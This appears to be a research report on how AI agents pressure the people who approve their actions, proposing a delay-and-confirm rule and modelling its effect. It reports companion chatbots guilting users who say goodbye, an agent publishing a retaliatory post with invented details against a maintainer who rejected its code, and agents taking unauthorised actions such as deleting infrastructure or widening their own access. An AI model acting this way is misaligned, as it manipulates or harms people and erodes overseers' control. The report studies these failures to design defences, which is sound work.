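The clearest examples of AI systems applying pressure come from apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Many of the companies behind these apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they gain when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

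Across five commercial apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used guilt, a teaser or some other pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie and 13.5% for Chai. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user was about to miss. In 13%, the chatbot wrote as though it could physically stop the user from leaving.

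A sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies in 200 goodbyes, so chatbots can evidently hold friendly conversations without them. Flourish offers mental wellbeing support and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. The test can't show whether the other companies wanted these replies or whether their language models produced them while playing affectionate characters.

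De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Some received a polite farewell, and others received a reply based on lines the apps had used. Everyone could leave straight away or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average number of further messages |
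|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Grabbing the person's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

A goodbye is a refusal to keep talking, so these replies are close to repeated requests. They delayed people but usually didn't change their minds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not guilt or enjoyment. Many of the angry people apparently stayed just long enough to object.

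About 43% of the people who wrote again did so politely, and some softened their exit to avoid offending the chatbot. The door-to-door seller relied on the same good manners when White let him into the living room. Some people seem to feel an obligation towards software that talks. An agent that asks for permission in a friendly way could benefit from this, whether or not its developers intend it to. But staying for another minute is a very small concession, and it doesn't show that the same people would approve a deletion to be polite.

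### A model with something to sell

Google DeepMind has tested whether a general-purpose model uses such tactics when it has a goal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to win them over to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

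The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common, and false urgency was less common. Another language model counted the tactics, after the researchers had compared its judgements with people's.

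The 8.8% rate is more relevant to overseers, because nobody normally tells a programming agent to manipulate its user. But Gemini's whole task was to change somebody's mind. A programming agent's goal is to fix a fault or write a program, so it may have less reason to use such tactics, particularly when the user is likely to approve anyway. None of the conversations involved asking for permission, so the rate for agents could be much lower or higher.

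The manipulative tactics also did little to help the model persuade people. On policy and finance, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, often with no clear difference between the two. Appeals to guilt or fear went with less change in people's beliefs, but they may not have caused it, because the model may have used them when a person was already resisting. A developer therefore can't tell how many people gave in by counting manipulative phrases.

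### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a person who had rejected its work. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and helps decide which changes to accept. Shambaugh rejected a proposal from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) records the rejection in Shambaugh's own words.

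The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity. It presented some invented details as facts. In a second post it listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". Shambaugh did not change the decision, and the agent later apologised.

The attack was a form of attrition, but it involved no repeated request, so a limit on how often the agent could submit the same change would not have prevented it. Shambaugh believes the tactic would work today on someone with more to hide. Other maintainers who read the post might also hesitate to refuse the next agent.

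The agent may not have acted alone. Its owner later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered or read the post. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up with the same main title, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. The evidence that the agent acted on its own includes the speed of the posts and a style very different from the owner's.

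The owner also published the file that described the agent's personality. The file included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back against intimidation. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its few rules was not to be unpleasant. The owner did not know when the line about standing down had appeared, because the agent could edit the file. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually told it to reply without asking. An owner who tells an agent to be stubborn and then doesn't watch it can therefore end up with one that punishes refusals, even without wanting that.

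### Asking again after a refusal

Little seems to be documented about the most ordinary kind of pressure, which is an agent asking its overseer again after a refusal. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, would be the obvious place to report it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers related behaviour, such as risky actions the model takes on its own initiative, and reports an improvement over the previous Sonnet model. Repeated requests would need a separate measure, because a model could take fewer risks on its own and still pester people for permission.

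Claude Code is designed to ask again in some cases. When its automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user to allow it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The user can then be asked to approve an action that the automated check has already blocked. This is not pressure, since the user has the final say and has not refused anything yet. But such requests are rarer than the old prompts and more likely to be dangerous, so approving them out of habit would do more harm.

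Agents can also carry on without asking, as Codex did after one practitioner had refused several requests. An overseer who is tired of requests can still refuse them, but has no chance to refuse when the agent doesn't ask. The security company NeuralTrust reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the largest version of that model took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These included deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials.

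## Would delay and confirmation protect people who oversee AI?

Anyone with a clock and a record of requests can check whether an agent followed a timing rule. Nobody has to decide whether a fifth request was harassment or whether a deadline was real, because the same waiting period applies to every request. The dispute over Orange Polska's couriers had to go to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas anyone could have checked whether a customer had waited a day by comparing two timestamps.

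This advantage is bigger with AI agents than with sellers. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command without any pressure from the agent, so a ban on pressure would not have prevented those approvals. A delay would still have applied, and an agent can't shorten a delay by making its request more persuasive.

### A model rule

Suppose an agent and its overseer worked under this rule:

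- If the overseer agrees to something that loosens oversight, the agreement lapses unless they confirm it after at least a day in which the AI has not contacted them about it.
- If the overseer refuses, the AI can't make the request again for a week.
- If the overseer orders the AI to stop, it stops at once.

Loosening oversight means giving the agent wider access or letting it skip a check, for example by switching off its sandbox or clicking "don't ask again". Running a program's tests doesn't count, so the rule doesn't cover most daily requests. The agent can continue other work during the wait. When the one-day wait ends, the software sends a reminder in fixed wording, because in the Australian experiment on purchases nobody confirmed without a reminder.

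The rule treats approvals and stops differently because a mistaken approval can be harder to reverse. Someone who stops an agent by mistake loses some work but can restart it, while someone who mistakenly gives it an administrator's powers may be unable to undo what it does with them.

Online gambling firms in Britain already follow a similar rule for deposit limits, which customers can set to cap how much they pay into their accounts. Under the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, a customer who wants to raise a limit must wait at least 24 hours and then actively confirm the change, while a reduction normally takes effect immediately. Only the customer can ask for an increase. The model rule is less strict in that respect, since it lets the AI propose loosening its own oversight.

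Some respondents to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* wanted gamblers to wait longer before they could raise their deposit limits. The Commission kept the minimum at 24 hours, saying that a much longer wait might lead customers to avoid setting limits or to remove them. People who oversee AI could react in the same way, since many already switch off permission checks. Other respondents pointed out that customers could avoid the wait by adding a new limit for a different period. The Commission replied that any change that immediately raises the amount a customer can deposit should count as an increase.

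A timing rule therefore also requires someone to judge which requests loosen oversight, and people may disagree about this. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by a programming agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Still, a developer can settle most cases in advance by listing permissions and settings, without knowing what an agent will say about them, whereas deciding what counts as pressure requires someone to interpret each conversation.

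### How much it might help

Suppose an agent keeps making a request that the overseer should refuse, and the overseer has a 5% chance of approving it each time (a figure made up for illustration). If each answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 requests and 19% for four.

If the agent must wait a week between requests, it can make four in a month-long job, which would keep the risk at 19%. In a 20-week job, it can make all 20 requests and the risk climbs back to 64%. Long projects would therefore also need a cap on the total number of requests.

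Suppose the overseer also has to confirm each yes. If *p* is the chance of a wrongful first yes and *q* is the share of those that the overseer later confirms, the chance that at least one gets through in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. If the second judgement is independent of the first, *q* is also 5%, and the risk over 20 requests falls to 5%. But if overseers confirm nine in ten of their wrongful first approvals, the risk is 60%, hardly better than with no confirmation.

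| Arrangement | Risk if the chance of a yes stays at 5% | Risk if it rises by one point after each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests, no confirmation | 64% | 96% |
| 4 requests, no confirmation | 19% | 24% |
| 20 requests, independent confirmation | 5% | 14% |
| 20 requests, nine in ten approvals confirmed | 60% | 94% |
| 4 requests, nine in ten approvals confirmed | 17% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, the chance of a first yes is 5% on the first request, 6% on the second and 24% on the twentieth, and a yes that lapses counts as a refusal. If refusing tires people in this way, limiting requests is much more valuable, because it removes the later requests that are most likely to succeed. Each refusal could instead halve the chance of a yes, in which case 20 requests would carry a risk of about 10% and four would carry about 9%, so the limit would hardly matter. Experiments have not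 yet shown which pattern is closer to the truth.

If the chance of wrongly approving each request stays at 5%, asking overseers to confirm any approval across 20 requests protects them as well as a limit of four requests only if they withdraw at least about four in five of their wrongful approvals. That seems a lot to expect from people reconsidering their own decisions.

Confirmation could also increase the risk. Some buyers sign more readily when they know they can cancel, and overseers might likewise say yes more readily when they know their first yes isn't final. If this doubled the chance of a wrongful first yes to 10%, and overseers still confirmed nine in ten of those, the chance of at least one wrongful approval over 20 requests would be 85%, compared with 64% without confirmation.

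So the protection depends heavily on how independent a person's second judgement is of the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. People evidently don't repeat all their errors, and they repeat fewer after a long gap.

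*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* gives less reason to rely on a delay. People compared photographs of unfamiliar faces in three rounds. Their answers in the last two rounds had a correlation of 0.75, which fell only to 0.68 when there was more time between rounds. Combining a person's answers improved accuracy by a few points, but the longer gap did not significantly increase the benefit. No agent was asking these participants for a particular answer, and one can't convert a correlation into a value for *q*. Still, a one-day delay probably wouldn't make an overseer's second judgement close to independent of the first.

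### Which unwanted approvals it would stop

The rule should work best against repeated requests meant to wear an overseer down. An overseer who expects ten more requests this afternoon has a reason to give in, and the week's wait removes that reason if they know about the rule. If they have already said yes just to end the matter, they can let the approval lapse by not confirming it the next day.

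A delay also makes invented urgency mostly ineffective, because there is no point in claiming that permission must come within the hour if none can take effect that soon. Guilt about having just refused something should mostly fade by the next day.

The rule would do little about habituation, because most of the prompts that people approve without reading are about single actions, which it doesn't cover. If it did cover them, someone who approved a hundred actions on Monday would have a hundred confirmations on Tuesday, as well as new requests, and would probably click through the confirmations too.

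The numbers are also much worse for habituation. Testers in Anthropic's study approved about 86% of the planted commands the first time they saw them. A limit on repeat requests can't help when the first request usually succeeds. Even a completely independent second confirmation would let through about three-quarters of such commands.

A limit on each agent's requests also doesn't limit how many an overseer gets in total. Someone overseeing 50 agents could receive a new request every few minutes even if no agent repeats one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists failures of concern, including oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene.

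The rule protects overseers least when they sincerely believe something false. Suppose an agent honestly but mistakenly reports that it is safe to switch off one monitoring system because a second is running. The overseer's initial approval and the confirmation a day later would both depend on that false report. The delay gives someone time to check the report, but the rule doesn't require anyone to do so.

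Gamblers' experience suggests that a strong wish can outlast a much longer delay. In *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, a gambler in treatment described setting a limit, sitting out a three-week wait and then raising the limit. Heirene et al. found that many customers who set limits later changed them, typically by raising or removing them. A mistaken belief about a computer system differs from a recurring urge to gamble, but in both cases the reason for saying yes remains when the wait ends.

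### Waiting is not reconsidering

A request can sit in someone's inbox for a day without that person thinking about it again. People who reviewed agents' code on GitHub became slower to respond but commented less. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a reviewer took and whether they approved (a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be due to chance).

In *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, a German focus group study, a gambler described the five-minute break that an online provider imposed after each hour of play: "you just go to the toilet or grab something to eat". By this account, the break did not prompt reflection. An overseer may likewise approve yesterday's request without reflecting on it if the confirmation screen shows it with a large "confirm" button.

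A better confirmation screen could help the overseer reconsider by describing the request again, hiding their answer from the day before, and asking them to decide afresh. It could also show what the agent has gained from earlier approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's actions. One group saw the agent's history in chronological order, and another saw the same facts arranged to show their combined consequences. The second arrangement would suit a confirmation screen, because five small extensions of an agent's access can look harmless when considered one at a time.

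### Emergencies

No workable rule could make every request wait a day. If an attack has locked an agent out of a system it needs to repair, its overseer may have to grant wider access within minutes. But an exception for emergencies brings back some of the problem that the timing rule avoids, because someone has to decide whether the emergency is real, with little time to check.

Even a few exceptions remove much of the benefit. In the example with 20 requests and an independent confirmation, the risk was 5%. If two of the 20 count as emergencies and take effect without confirmation, the risk rises to about 14%. This assumes that overseers judge emergencies as well as other requests, and they may well judge them worse.

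Exceptions matter less if the overseer can handle most emergencies by stopping something, since an order to stop needs no confirmation. When a disk is about to fill up, the overseer can pause the job that is filling it, then take time to decide whether the agent should have permission to delete files. If stopping would do harm, the emergency permission should cover only the action needed and expire within hours. Making it permanent would still require the ordinary wait.

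### Taking routine approvals away

An alternative is to ask people only about a few large decisions, not routine actions. Anthropic has partly done this by making an automated check the default. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain, and mentions reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests that people take plans seriously.

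This answer deals with habituation, which the timing rule does little to address. If a person's attention is limited, sending them every request can be worse than sending only some. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets less reliable with each one. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions and allowed the rest automatically.

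The simulation had no human participants, so it shows only what would follow if people tired in this way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had less encouraging results. The experiment compared three ways of giving permission, with 113 people supervising a simulated day of agent actions. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

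Participants who had to approve every action saw 18 prompts and blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions. In another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent people the other ten, including all seven they should have questioned. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, so seeing fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more careful.

The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who approved everything by hand. Perhaps they felt that being asked was protection enough, and a confirmation requirement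 could give people the same false sense of safety.

Yan's study is a weak test of fatigue, because participants spent only about two minutes making all their decisions. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomized. But the study suggests that shortening the list of prompts is not enough, and that people may also need to see why a particular request is unusual.

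Taking approvals away from people also means that something else has to make those decisions. If a person handles four of the 20 requests in the earlier example and a machine handles the other 16, the chance that the person wrongly allows at least one falls to 19%. The chance that either of them does is about 31% if the machine wrongly allows 1% of its requests, and returns to 64% if it wrongly allows 5%.

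The automated check's error rate depends heavily on the kind of request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

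The two answers are compatible, because an automated check can handle the routine prompts while the timing rule applies to the few decisions that change what the agent is allowed to do. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action. If a person had still wanted to grant the wider role, a day's delay would have been reasonable, and an overseer with only one such decision that week could have given it proper attention.

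### Rotation, breaks and a second person

Changes to how people work could fill some of the remaining gaps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the attention and skill it requires. They recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes jobs between several overseers. They point out that these measures still work after an overseer's judgement has declined. Their paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation and does not test the measures on people who approve agents' actions.

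Rotating overseers is meant to counter habituation. Yu and colleagues also suggest it, along with a check on any reviewer who approves a long run of proposals. A new overseer is less used to the agent but also knows less about the job, and may not know why the previous overseer refused something. The record of refusals should therefore pass to the new overseer, and a week's wait that has already begun should continue when they take over.

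Breaks should help tired people, but they are unlikely to help someone who firmly believes a false report. A person who comes back to a longer queue may also hurry through it. A sensible compromise would be to schedule confirmations just after a break and keep them apart from routine work.

A second reviewer has the best chance of catching a sincere mistake. In guessing contests at Dutch casinos, averaging many guesses from one person was barely more accurate than averaging two guesses from different people. So if a colleague confirms the decision, the risk should be closer to the 5% in the table than to the 60%. But the colleague has to check the facts independently, because two people who read the same mistaken report about a monitoring system will probably both approve switching off the other monitoring system.

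Withholding the agent's arguments from the second reviewer might also help. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the actions Claude is trying to take, but not Claude's messages, so that Claude's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. The company accepts that the check loses some useful context. A human reviewer could also start without the agent's arguments or the first overseer's answer, then look up any facts the decision depends on.

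Many overseers have no colleague to ask for a second review. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate oversight from the people who benefit when the AI's work goes ahead, but a person using an agent at home usually both oversees it and benefits from its work. An automated check would have to serve as that person's second reviewer.

### A trial of the rule

No published experiment seems to have tested a day's delay on people who approve an AI agent's actions. Designers may not have considered it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts approval systems by six features, including what the user approves, what triggers the request and how much information the user sees. The six features do not include how long an approval takes to come into effect.

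The closest trial found for this report tested a ten-second pause. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered science questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. They also rated how much they trusted the AI. Whenever people in one group rated their trust above 8 out of 10, they were asked to consider the advice carefully and had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. This group was less likely to follow bad advice than people who never had to wait, and more of their final answers were correct.

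This is mildly encouraging, though each group had only about 30 people. During the pause, people were told to think while the question and the advice stayed on the screen. In another group, people with low trust waited ten seconds for the advice while the screen showed a message that the AI was thinking, and this did not help. The two pauses were for different people and different problems, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results fit the idea that a wait is useful only when people have something to think about.

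A proper test would have to last about four weeks, so that the week-long wait could have an effect. Participants would supervise a simulated agent for a short time each day. As in Anthropic's study, the researchers would plant requests that can't do anything, and a separate panel would decide beforehand which ones an overseer ought to refuse. Some planted requests would be repeated word for word after a refusal. Others would include an invented deadline or a false claim that participants could check. The test would also need requests that participants ought to approve, and at least one real emergency.

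They would then assign participants at random to five groups:

- A yes takes effect at once.
- A yes takes effect after a day unless the person withdraws it.
- A yes lapses unless the same person confirms it after a day.
- A yes lapses unless someone else confirms it after a day.
- An automated check handles routine requests, and the person decides only the large ones, with immediate effect.

Within each group, the agent could repeat refused requests daily for half of the participants and weekly for the rest. Comparing withdrawal with confirmation would show how much the results depend on the default, and comparing the two kinds of confirmation would show how much it helps to involve someone new.

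The most important result would be how the share of wrongful approvals that people confirm compares with the share of good approvals they confirm. If both are around 90%, the rule adds work with little benefit. If people confirm 90% of the good approvals and fewer than 20% of the wrongful ones, the rule would do about as well as the limit of four in the example.

About 100 wrongful first approvals in a group would be enough to estimate that share to within roughly ten percentage points. If only 5% of planted requests are wrongly approved, each group would need 2,000 requests, or four for each of 500 people. Far fewer people would be needed if participants are as careless as Anthropic's testers, so a small pilot should come first.

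The researchers should also let participants switch the rule off and count how many do, since overseers in a hurry may have little patience with it.
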